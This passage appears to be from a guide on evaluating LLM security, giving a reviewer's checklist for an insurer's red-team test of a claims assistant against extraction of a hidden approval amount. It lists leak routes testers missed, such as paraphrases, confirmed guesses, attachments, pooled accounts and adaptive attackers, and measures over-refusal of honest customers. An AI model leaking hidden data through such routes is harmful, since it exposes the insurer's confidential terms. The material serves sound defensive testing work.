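### A reviewer's checklist for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer's staff run a first test and report success. From one account, they sent 300 messages, half of them from a published list of extraction requests and half of them questions proposing the true approval amount. Their scoring rule, written beforehand, counted only a planted string as a leak. The string never appeared in the defended assistant's answers, but the undefended copy disclosed it 90 times. The defended assistant also answered all 60 honest questions. A reviewer can then compare this report with the threat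 model.

| Question | Finding | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does every granted capability have a test group? | No tests of attachments, altered requests, reply times, changed forms or pooled accounts | Add the missing groups |
| Did the testers use the full budget? | 300 messages of a possible 3,000, and one account of three | Run complete campaigns |
| Did they see what a customer sees? | They read the chat but not the claim files | Include the claim files |
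| Did the leak criterion come first, and does it match the threat model? | It came first, but it ignores paraphrases and confirmed guesses | Use the threat model's success criterion |
| Does the undefended copy leak? | Yes, in 90 of 300 attempts | None |
| Can the test distinguish a leak from agreement? | No, because the testers proposed only the true amount | Propose wrong amounts equally often, and randomise the true one |
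| Did the attacker know the design and adapt? | No, the requests were fixed | Add automated search and human testers who have read the design |
| Did the test use the real hidden text? | The real prompt and customer tools, but no question triggered the water-damage skill | Add claims that load the skill |
| What leak rate is still possible? | Up to 1% per message, if the attempts were independent | Aim for 59 campaigns without a leak |
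| How many honest customers might it refuse? | Up to 4.9%, since 60 questions are too few to show less | Ask at least 300 difficult honest questions, and check that the answers are correct |
| Has anyone tested the trusted components? | No record of tests of the login, tool permissions or gateway | Test each from a customer's account |
| When does the result expire? | The report gives no date or model version | Repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, tools or filters |

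The first report supports only a narrow statement: 300 fixed requests from one account did not make the assistant print a planted string. If the insurer makes the corrections and 59 campaigns then produce no leak, it can publish something stronger:

In 59 simulated campaigns, each with three accounts and up to 3,000 messages, attackers who knew the design of our defence caused no leaks, as defined in our threat model. For attackers like these, the chance of a leak in a 30-day campaign is below 5%, at 95% confidence. This result applies to the model, prompt, tools and filters in use on the date of the test.
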